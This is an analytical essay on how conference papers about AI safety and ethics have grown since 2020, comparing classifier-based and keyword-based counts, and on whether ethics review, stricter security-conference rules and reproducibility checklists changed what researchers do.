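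Many people who write about safety or ethics seem to do so only occasionally. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on these subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 authors, 78% appeared on only one paper. Some were probably students who left research, or newcomers who have not had time for a second paper. But many must be researchers who mostly work on something else, as one would expect if the subject had spread beyond a small group of enthusiasts.

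### How many papers are about safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, has the most detailed count of safety papers. It draws on 69,290 main-track papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at seven mainstream venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three conferences on ethics and society. Silva and Oduro wanted to test their argument that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people, so they first had to identify which papers were about safety. None of those papers named a Black community in its abstract.

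A language model classified each paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning from its title and abstract, with instructions to keep doubtful papers in ethics or safety at this stage. A related model then rated how central the concern was to each paper, and papers that treated it as a side note were removed. This left 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety, together 9.2% of the total.

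| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Ethics papers also increased, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so their share stayed between about 5% and 7%. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. Mainstream venues accounted for 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers.

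To estimate the error in these labels, Silva had a model from a different company repeat both steps on samples of papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases (kappa 0.89). They agreed on whether the concern was central in 85% of cases, but kappa was only 0.46. One author then read the disputed papers. In 18 of 30 disputes about whether to keep a paper, the author agreed with the other company's model, each time because the main model had kept a paper about something else. In 29 of 34 disputes about centrality, the author agreed with the main model. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so the overall error rate is unknown.

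Errors of this size can't have created the rise, but they affect how steep it looks. Filtering on the label with the weakest agreement removed most of the safety papers from the early years. Before that step, the share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, which implies 2% to 2.5% in 2020 and about 8% in 2025. Safety's share grew three- to fourfold by this looser count, compared with thirteenfold by the strict count. The increase is about six percentage points by either count, so that is the better number to quote.

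The definition of safety has a larger effect. Silva deliberately used a narrow one, covering research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. This definition puts a paper on fooling an image classifier under reliability and a paper on fooling a chatbot under safety. A research group that published the first in 2020 and the second in 2025 would count as having moved into safety, although it was asking much the same question about a newer kind of model.

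Broader definitions show much less growth. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's HAI institute, used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. The number of these papers on security and safety rose from 168 in 2020 to 641 in 2025. That was about 3.1% of all papers accepted at these conferences in 2020 and 4.0% in 2025, using the totals in Silva's tables. Responsible AI as a whole, which also includes fairness, privacy and transparency, has stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019.

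Some of the Stanford figures change sharply within a year, though. At AAAI, the share of papers on responsible AI fell from about 13% to 8% in one year. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of such papers from the United States halved from 788 to 394, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812. Research communities rarely change direction that quickly, so part of these swings may come from how the report identified papers or assigned them to countries.

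| Count | Papers searched | How it identified safety papers | Growth in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, strict | 10 conferences, 2020–25 | Language model, narrow definition | 0.5% to 6.4% |
| Silva, before the second pass | Same | Same, including side notes | About 2–2.5% to 8% |
| Stanford HAI, security and safety | 6 conferences, 2020–25 | Keywords | About 3.1% to 4.0% |

A fourth estimate comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which reports 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers at these conferences grew more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, though that multiple means little because it starts from a handful of papers. The increase was especially fast between 2023 and 2024, as in Silva's separate count.

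Silva also compared labels with Roytburg and Miller, who count robustness, verification and explanations of a model's decisions as part of safety. The two studies largely agreed about ethics papers. But of the 1,882 papers that appeared in both collections and that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's first pass labelled only 27% as safety. It labelled 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, often because the papers used a word like "safe" in a different technical sense.

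The broader meaning of "safety" is also the older one. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the number of papers per year had been rising since 2016. Work on making models robust was therefore well established before chatbots became popular. The recent growth is in a narrower area, mostly research on aligning, interpreting, attacking and defending large language models.

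### Rules, workshops or chatbots

The timing is evidence against the conference rules being the main cause of the growth in safety research. By the strict count, safety made up only 1.5% of papers in 2023, three years after the first impact statements, and its share didn't jump until 2024. A delayed effect is possible because researchers need time to change direction, but most machine learning projects take months.

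Ethics research is a better test of whether the rules changed what researchers study. The rules are mostly about privacy, bias, consent and the treatment of workers, so any change should show there first. Based on Silva's figures, ethics made up about 4.1% of papers at the mainstream venues over the six years and 4.2% in 2025, which gives no sign of the field turning towards ethics. The rules may have kept ethics from losing ground, as many other topics did when language models took over, since keeping a constant share of a field that nearly tripled in size required hundreds of additional papers.

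The growth of safety research probably did little to expand ethics research, since the two groups of researchers are somewhat separate. Roytburg and Miller traced chains of co-authors and found that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, so it is not very surprising that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups. With random labels, the figure was still 53%.

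The arrival of chatbots explains the timing of the growth in safety research much better than the workshops do. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. There were 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Safety research, in the narrow sense, needs capable models to study, and these had suddenly become widely available.

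Comparing growth rates gives a rough idea of how much this explains. From 2023 to 2025, the share of papers about language models grew 2.4 times. Safety's share grew 4.3 times by Silva's strict count, but only about 2.5 times by the looser one, which includes papers that treated safety as a side note. The two studies cover different sets of conferences, so small differences between these numbers mean nothing. Safety research therefore outgrew language model research by the strict count and kept pace with it by the looser one. If the strict count is right, something besides the supply of models must have drawn researchers to safety, or led them to centre papers on it that would once have mentioned it only in passing.

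Demand from companies is one possible explanation for the change in what safety papers study. A firm that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and withstand users who try to trick it. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of safety papers about understanding how models work fell from 56% to 33%, while the share about attacking, defending, restricting and testing models rose from 18% to 60%. Companies would pay to solve the problems in this second group, but people worried about catastrophe would also want to solve them, so we can't tell from the choice of topics which motive was stronger. The effect of funding is equally hard to isolate, since governments and foundations began to support safety research at around the time that chatbots made it urgent, and most researchers say they want more safety research.

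The workshops' influence should be easiest to see in the topics that they promoted and companies had less reason to promote. These topics remain rare in the main tracks. Silva found only 28 papers (1.3% of safety papers) mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This figure is somewhat misleading because each paper is counted only under its main topic. Another 113 papers were about scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and many researchers study interpretability because they worry about deception. Much research on these dangers also appears outside conferences, in company reports and on forums. Still, the main sessions included little work on the risks for which the 2022 workshop offered prizes.

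Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals, hardly grew between 2020 and 2025. Silva writes that it almost disappeared, and its share of safety papers did fall from 18% to 0.6%, but those shares work out to six of 34 papers in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025. The amount of theory stayed small and roughly constant while work on language models grew much larger. The new safety researchers apparently did not adopt the older agenda.

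Rapid growth is also common in machine learning. Papers on diffusion models, the method behind most image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, according to Khanbayov and Kurban. That growth did not require an ethics rule or a campaign about existential risk. Researchers follow promising new techniques, and the language models of 2023 created many promising new problems, including some about safety.

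Workshops might still have had an effect by preparing some of the people who led the later growth. Workshop selection could provide a fairer test. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the conference received 106 workshop proposals and accepted 63, and that the organizers would have liked to accept many more. If the conference published the rejected proposals, researchers could test whether topics that narrowly won a workshop grew faster in later years than topics that narrowly missed one.

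### Safety as a label

Some of the growth could be a change of wording, because authors have a reason to describe existing work as a contribution to a subject once it becomes fashionable. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts depends on how authors describe their work. Silva's second pass removed 31% of the papers first classed as safety because safety was only a side note, compared with 19% for ethics. That pass can't detect papers that present safety as their main goal but would have been the same without it.

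The measurements used in safety papers raise a similar problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models on safety, measure anything distinct from general capability. The team collected many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the one number that best summarises the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

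*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, closely tracked models' general capabilities. A developer could score better on these benchmarks by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge, which counts a model as safer if it knows less.

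A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because more capable models may really be more truthful, and users benefit if they are. But work on capabilities would have produced that improvement anyway, so a paper that reports it is weak evidence that safety research has changed anything. Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks and models, not a sample of conference papers, so their result doesn't show what fraction of the 1,282 safety papers from 2025 depend on such tests. Silva's count also leaves out the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, where many new safety tests appear.

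Some safety researchers had worried about this earlier. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and argues for improving the balance between safety and capabilities. It includes a form, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to analyse how their own safety papers bear on existential risk. Researchers can fill in this form with little thought, as happened with the conference checklists, but it at least covers the weak point of much safety research.

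Some evidence suggests that the growth is more than relabelling. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, was the main topic of 422 papers, which would be hard to classify as anything other than safety research. The safety label is probably least certain for papers on interpretability and alignment training, which together make up more than half of Silva's safety papers. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so researchers can describe the same experiment as safety research or as product improvement.

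### The rest of the field

Safety has become a substantial speciality without displacing much other research. Even if every safety paper is genuine, most researchers still work on other things. In Silva's count, papers about neither safety nor ethics fell from 95% of the total in 2020 to 88% in 2025, but their number rose from about 6,600 to 17,700. For each additional safety paper, the ten conferences accepted about nine additional papers on ordinary subjects.

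Many researchers have taken up safety questions while keeping the methods they already knew, so the new speciality also works much like the rest of the field. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while only around 1% study people and even fewer examine a system in use. Silva regards this as a serious failing, because researchers have documented much of the harm to Black communities by studying participants and deployed products and by conducting audits. Safety researchers could answer that a danger from future systems has no victims to interview yet.

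*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) provides the best baseline for judging whether ordinary papers changed after the requirements were introduced. The researchers read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all before the requirements, and recorded the reasons authors gave for their work. Authors mostly appealed to values internal to the field, such as performance, generalisation and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

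All of these papers came out before the first impact statement, so they cannot show what the requirement did, but they help to interpret the statements. Efficiency was another of the values that authors cited most often before 2020, and also the most common theme in the impact statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read. When NeurIPS asked authors how their work might affect society, many gave the reasons they already used to justify their research.

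In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues analysed computer vision papers and the patents that cite them. Most of these papers and patents enabled the targeting of human bodies or body parts. Five times as many papers were linked to patents that enable surveillance in the 2010s as in the 1990s, though part of that increase must be due to the growth of the field. The team also found that authors often wrote about "objects" instead of mentioning people, which would make such papers easier for an ethics-minded reviewer to miss.

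This comparison also ends with the 2010s, too early to test the conference rules. Companies often file patents years after the research they cite, so if the rules at CVPR had persuaded people to abandon surveillance research in 2021, the effect on patents might only be appearing now. The study does show how strong the existing trend was. A paragraph on consequences would have had to outweigh decades of established problems, datasets and commercial customers.

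The growth of diffusion models is some evidence that ethics rules have not changed what researchers choose to study since 2020. In 2021, software that generates realistic faces was among the typical reasons for an ethics flag at NeurIPS. Within four years, diffusion models, the leading method for generating images, had become one of the largest research topics in the field. Many of those papers are about video, molecules or mathematics rather than faces, and there might have been even more without the rules, but researchers were clearly not avoiding the broader technique.

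Repeating the study by Birhane and colleagues with papers from 2024 and 2025 would be a more direct test. It should cover the introductions, where authors explain why they chose the problem, and exclude the impact statements and checklists.

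## Comparison cases: earlier review, stricter review and rules that can be checked

Ethics review at machine learning conferences comes after the research is finished, rarely leads to rejection and often depends on taking authors at their word. The comparison cases in this section each differ in one or more of these ways. Stanford University reviews some AI projects before funding them. A leading computer security conference has rejected papers for leaving out a discussion of ethics. Machine learning conferences also have rules about sharing code, and any reader can check whether a paper follows them. These cases differ from ordinary ethics review in many other ways too, so they can suggest, but not prove, which features matter.

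### Review before the money arrives

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues explain in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) that they tied the review to grants because most AI research at the university needs no approval from an institutional review board, but nearly all researchers need money. HAI, the university's institute for AI, agreed to withhold grants until applicants had completed the review.

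Applicants submit their proposal with a statement of at least a page. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also propose principles for reducing those risks and explain how their project's design follows those principles. The founders added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely.

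HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends only those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, including one from a related field and one from a different discipline. The panel has included philosophers, historians, anthropologists and doctors. It meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then either approves a project with comments or asks the applicants to respond before it makes a recommendation. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

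One team, for example, wanted to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether schools might replace teachers with the tutors and which students' data would train them. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those who were unlikely to drop out anyway. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and testing them with diverse groups of students.

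In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), or 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panellists raised an ethical issue that the applicants' statement had not mentioned.

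### How much the Stanford review changed

In a survey of the seed grant researchers, 15 of 26 (58%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project. Five of the 15 agreed only "somewhat". The panel had sent back the projects of six respondents, and four of them reported an influence, compared with 11 of the other 20. These groups are too small to compare, but most of the people who reported an influence had never had to revise anything. If their answers are accurate, writing the statement and reading the comments was enough to influence their designs.

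The interviews clarify what "influenced" meant. Of 16 grantees, four could name something concrete they had changed. An engineer working on well-being in buildings said the panel's strong reaction had made the team consider turning the whole project into research on privacy. Another team changed how it worked with local experts, and a third changed its approach to privacy and misuse. Six more grantees were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to shape their projects. Five saw no effect on their design. The last said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, so even a review at the funding stage came too late for that project.

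Four out of 16 is 25%, not far from the 17% of flagged ICLR papers in which Nishi and colleagues found a change of procedure or method. But the two figures are hardly comparable, because the Stanford one relies on what grantees told an interviewer, and with so few interviews the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The kind of change is more informative than the rate. A new research question is a change of agenda, which a reviewer can hardly bring about in a paper that is already finished.

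Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. They have no record of how the researchers thought or behaved before the review, and a few applicants had chosen this grant programme because of the review. The survey reached researchers on 23 of the 35 seed projects, and those who found the review pointless may have been less likely to answer. Respondents might also want another grant from the same institute. Most (73%) thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which gave them a reason to approve of it even if it changed nothing. One engineer whose project went through several rounds said the last reply felt like "busy work" because the questions would not change the design.

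The programme has since grown to over 160 reviewed proposals from more than 250 researchers, worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. Bias was a risk in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter also describes a team that planned to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel urged them to do more. They consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. This is far more effort than most conference authors put into an impact statement. But the letter gives no new count of changed designs, so the first-year figures are still the best evidence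 on how often the review affects research.

Even if those figures are right, timing may not be the main reason for them. Every Stanford proposal had at least two readers from different disciplines, and applicants could talk to the people who ran the review. The programme handled 160 proposals in its first few years, whereas NeurIPS reviewers flag several times as many papers in one year. Many of the Stanford projects were also in medicine, earth science or social science, where researchers may be more used to ethical questions. The comparison shows that review can affect a project's direction if it comes early enough, but a conference that moved its usual review earlier should not expect the same results.

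### Whether NeurIPS inspired reviews elsewhere

Luccioni and colleagues reported that NeurIPS helped prompt the ethics reviews at Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford. If so, the conference may have changed more research through those institutions than through its own decisions.

The founders of the Stanford review give a different account of how it began. In *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Michael Bernstein says it started with an email from the philosopher Debra Satz. Writing about an unsuccessful grant application, she remarked that institutional review boards consider risks to human subjects but not to society. Bernstein, a computer scientist, connected that idea with grant funding and took it to the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had been pursuing similar goals in the social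 sciences.

In their 2021 paper, Bernstein and colleagues call requirements like the one at NeurIPS worthwhile, but mainly object that conferences enforce them only at the end of the research. They say they drew on Microsoft's research ethics programme, which dates from 2013. Stanford was also reviewing grants by 2020, the year NeurIPS first piloted ethics review. Few Stanford researchers seem to have encountered structured ethics review through a conference before, since only one of those interviewed named the NeurIPS requirement as an earlier experience of it.

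"Impetus" is therefore too strong a word for Stanford, although the publicity around NeurIPS may have helped the founders persuade their colleagues. It is wrong for Microsoft's 2013 programme. The claim could still be true of a newer process at Microsoft, or of DeepMind, and an account by the people who set up those reviews would help to settle it. Without one, the claim is weak evidence that conference rules spread to companies.

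### Security conferences and the power to reject

Computer security researchers look for weaknesses in systems that people depend on, so their experiments can harm people who never agreed to take part. In the best-known recent case, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, to see whether it would be accepted. They did not ask the developers for consent. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's four leading conferences, accepted the paper for 2021, but it was withdrawn after an outcry. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers had been told during peer review to consult their university's review board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects.

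The conferences responded with more formal procedures. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a 2026 study of these procedures, is based on 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with 20 researchers. Ten of the researchers were junior authors and ten were senior, nearly all of whom had chaired a conference programme or an ethics committee. Three of the four conferences now have a research ethics committee, whose work is much like ethics review at NeurIPS.

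USENIX Security, another of the four, went further in 2025 by requiring an ethics section in every paper and allowing an extra page for it. USENIX (2024) told authors to consider the ethics of their work even if they thought the section did not apply. One chair explained to the interviewers that the worst problems are in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics is relevant. USENIX also asked reviewers to evaluate the ethics of all submissions, which should catch some papers of the kind that technical reviewers at NeurIPS failed to flag.

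*Reflection, Education, Consistency* puts the rejection rate in USENIX Security's first cycle at over 20%, mainly because of missing ethics sections. The penalty was severe, but it mostly punished authors for omitting a text. A paper on a harmless project could be rejected for lacking an ethics section, even though a doubtful project with a fluent one would at least reach the reviewers.

### What chairs and authors said had changed

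Most of the changes interviewees described were in their awareness of ethics. More than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that exercise as a starting point for later papers. NeurIPS hoped to create this sort of lasting habit in 2020, but most papers left out impact once its impact statement became optional.

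Others complied with as little effort as possible. Two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. A chair said almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement, largely because of the rejections. One senior researcher compared it to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords. Penalizing papers that omit the section therefore reliably gets people to write one, but some of these sections will be as empty as the stock statements at ICML.

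Only a few comments were about conduct. A senior researcher said that some questionable studies from 15 years ago would be impossible today, and a junior one pointed out that papers with ethical problems still get published. Interviewees generally considered the right to reject papers on ethical grounds essential, and one former chair argued that people inclined to act unethically have no incentive to change if no paper is ever rejected for it. But one interviewee had seen a paper rejected for ethical reasons at one of the four conferences and then accepted at another. Rejection also comes too late to protect participants whom a study has already mistreated.

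Some conferences have instead published controversial papers with a note about their ethics on the first page, which still gives the authors the publication they wanted. Interviewees disagreed about whether the note works. One chair saw it as a warning to other researchers, and another thought the stigma would discourage them a little. Some senior researchers worried that it sets a bad precedent, particularly since authors often post a version without the note on a public server.

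The wording of the papers is consistent with a change in attitudes, but it is not evidence that the new penalties caused the change. Papers at the four conferences hardly ever used ethics-related terms in the late 2000s, and 22.3% did by 2024. The rise began in the early 2010s, roughly a decade before the first ethics committees and about when USENIX Security included its first sentence on ethics in a call for papers (2013). In 2024, the share was highest at USENIX Security (28.3%) and lowest at ACM CCS (16.5%), the only one of the four without a central ethics committee. Stricter procedures might explain that difference, but so might a larger number of studies with human participants.

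Authors also report unevenly on ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024. Authors who discussed ethics concentrated on review board approval, the protection of participants and responsible disclosure, and rarely weighed a study's harms against its benefits. They reported most on matters with an established procedure, and readers can check fairly easily whether they followed it. USENIX Security has since tried to broaden the discussion. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), the conference's 2026 rules require every submission to include an analysis of the people and groups that the research affects.

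Two senior interviewees recalled a service in security research that let authors ask for ethical advice about their papers. It closed because few people used it, and one explanation was that the authors who most needed advice were not thinking about ethics beforehand. Three junior researchers in the study said they would like to consult a committee early, so demand may have grown since then, or these researchers may not have known about the service. Stanford avoided the problem of low use by making its review a condition of funding.

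The security conferences are weak evidence about the effect of stricter penalties. The interviewers chose people for variety and warn that researchers who care about ethics were more likely to agree to talk. They could not reach anyone who had never published at the four conferences, including people whose papers were rejected on ethical grounds. Ethics review should also be easier in security, because the harms are often immediate, with an identifiable victim, and the norm of responsible disclosure is older than any of the committees. A machine learning reviewer who worries about how people might use a general method in five years has much less information to judge by.

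### Code that any reader can look for

Researchers call a result reproducible if others can follow the published description and reach the same conclusion, which is much easier with the original code and data. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist that asked about code, data and details such as the computers used. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR added an optional statement in 2022. These rules applied to many of the same authors as the ethics rules at about the same time, but compliance is easier to check because anyone can see whether a paper links to its code.

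In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers published at these five conferences from 2014 to 2024. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about seven kinds of documentation in each paper. On a random sample of 160 papers, the model's answers matched those of human readers 93% of the time for code and 97.5% for hardware, but only 80% for descriptions of the experimental setup.

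The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The share that used open datasets rose from 68% to 91%, and the share with both rose from 11% to 64%. This change in practice is bigger than any that researchers have measured for ethics, but it was well under way before the first checklist. The table shows the average yearly change, in percentage points, before and after NeurIPS introduced its checklist.

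| Documentation in the paper | Five conferences, 2014–18 | Five conferences, 2019–24 | NeurIPS, 2014–18 | NeurIPS, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | +4.2 | +5.8 | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Open datasets | +3.5 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| How the data was split for training and testing | +2.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Hardware | +0.5 | +7.6 | +0.8 | +11.7 |
| Software versions | −0.4 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
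| Experimental setup | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +3.1 |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm) | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

Code sharing at NeurIPS grew at almost the same rate before and after 2019. Coakley and colleagues then compared the trends at each conference before and after its own checklist or guideline. Of the 35 trends, covering seven kinds of documentation at five conferences, 15 became steeper. If each trend had been equally likely to steepen or flatten, there would have been an 84% chance of 15 or more steepening. They conclude that there is no evidence the checklists sped up the improvement, and suggest that both may have come from a wider movement towards open science.

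That conclusion is probably right for code, but the test is weaker than it looks. Some trends, such as open datasets at 91%, had to flatten because they were near their limit. ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist, so its later "trend" is the difference between two numbers. Comparing slopes can also miss a sudden jump. If many NeurIPS authors had started sharing code in 2019 and the share had then grown at its old rate, the slopes before and after would look the same.

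The test also counts things that a conference's checklist did not mention. Of the 26 trends that a checklist or guideline covered, 12 became steeper, compared with three of the nine that were not covered. At NeurIPS alone, five of the seven covered trends became steeper. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a modest effect is still possible, particularly at NeurIPS.

Hardware is the clear exception. The share of NeurIPS authors who described their computers hardly changed before 2019, then rose by nearly 12 percentage points a year. It also rose faster at each of the other four conferences after they introduced their rules, though the optional ICLR statement did not cover hardware. The same happened with the disclosure of crowdworkers' pay after the 2021 checklist. In both cases authors could answer a specific question in a sentence, without doing any new work. Checklists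 seem good at getting authors to report facts they already know, but naming a type of computer chip does not change how an experiment is done.

### Why code is an imperfect comparison

Researchers gain from sharing code because other people can build on it and cite the paper, and because it makes the results easier to believe. They gain much less from describing how people might misuse their work. The growth in code sharing shows that researchers can change a common practice within a decade when the change suits them. It doesn't show that a checkable ethics rule would succeed, because authors were already sharing more code without a rule.

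Even with code, readers can check only part of what matters. Coakley and colleagues counted a paper as open if it mentioned a link, whether or not the link still worked or the code was complete. In an earlier study that they cite, researchers could run the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not rerun any experiments. They took success rates from a replication study and applied them to every year. The rates were 86% for papers with code and data, based on seven papers, and 33% for papers with data alone, based on 15. Because the same rates were used throughout, the estimated rise reflects only the growth in sharing.

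The count of papers is otherwise reliable. For instance, the language model classed 10.3% of NeurIPS 2019 papers as theoretical, close to the 9% of submissions that authors had labelled that way, according to the report on that year's reproducibility programme. The study also found that papers with an author from industry began to be better documented than purely academic ones in 2018, a year before the first checklist. Companies have commercial reasons to keep code private, so this is a further sign that norms were changing without a formal requirement.

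USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* now requires authors to publish their code, data and other research materials, and the conference rejects a paper if they don't, even after accepting it. The *Submission instructions* for 2025 explain that a committee checks whether the materials are available before the final version is due. A promise to publish the code later does not satisfy the rule, so it is hard to comply in name only. Counting available materials before and after 2025, and comparing the change with that at another security conference, would test the effect of an enforced rule much better than the machine learning checklists allow.

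Conferences could check some ethical conduct in the same way. Two senior interviewees in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* suggested that authors submit their review board documents with the paper, much as they submit code. A committee could also ask to see the message warning a company about a flaw, or the consent form that participants signed. This would work best for duties to particular people, such as participants and the owners of a vulnerable system. Authors have no comparable document to show that they thought carefully about surveillance or the misuse of a general method.
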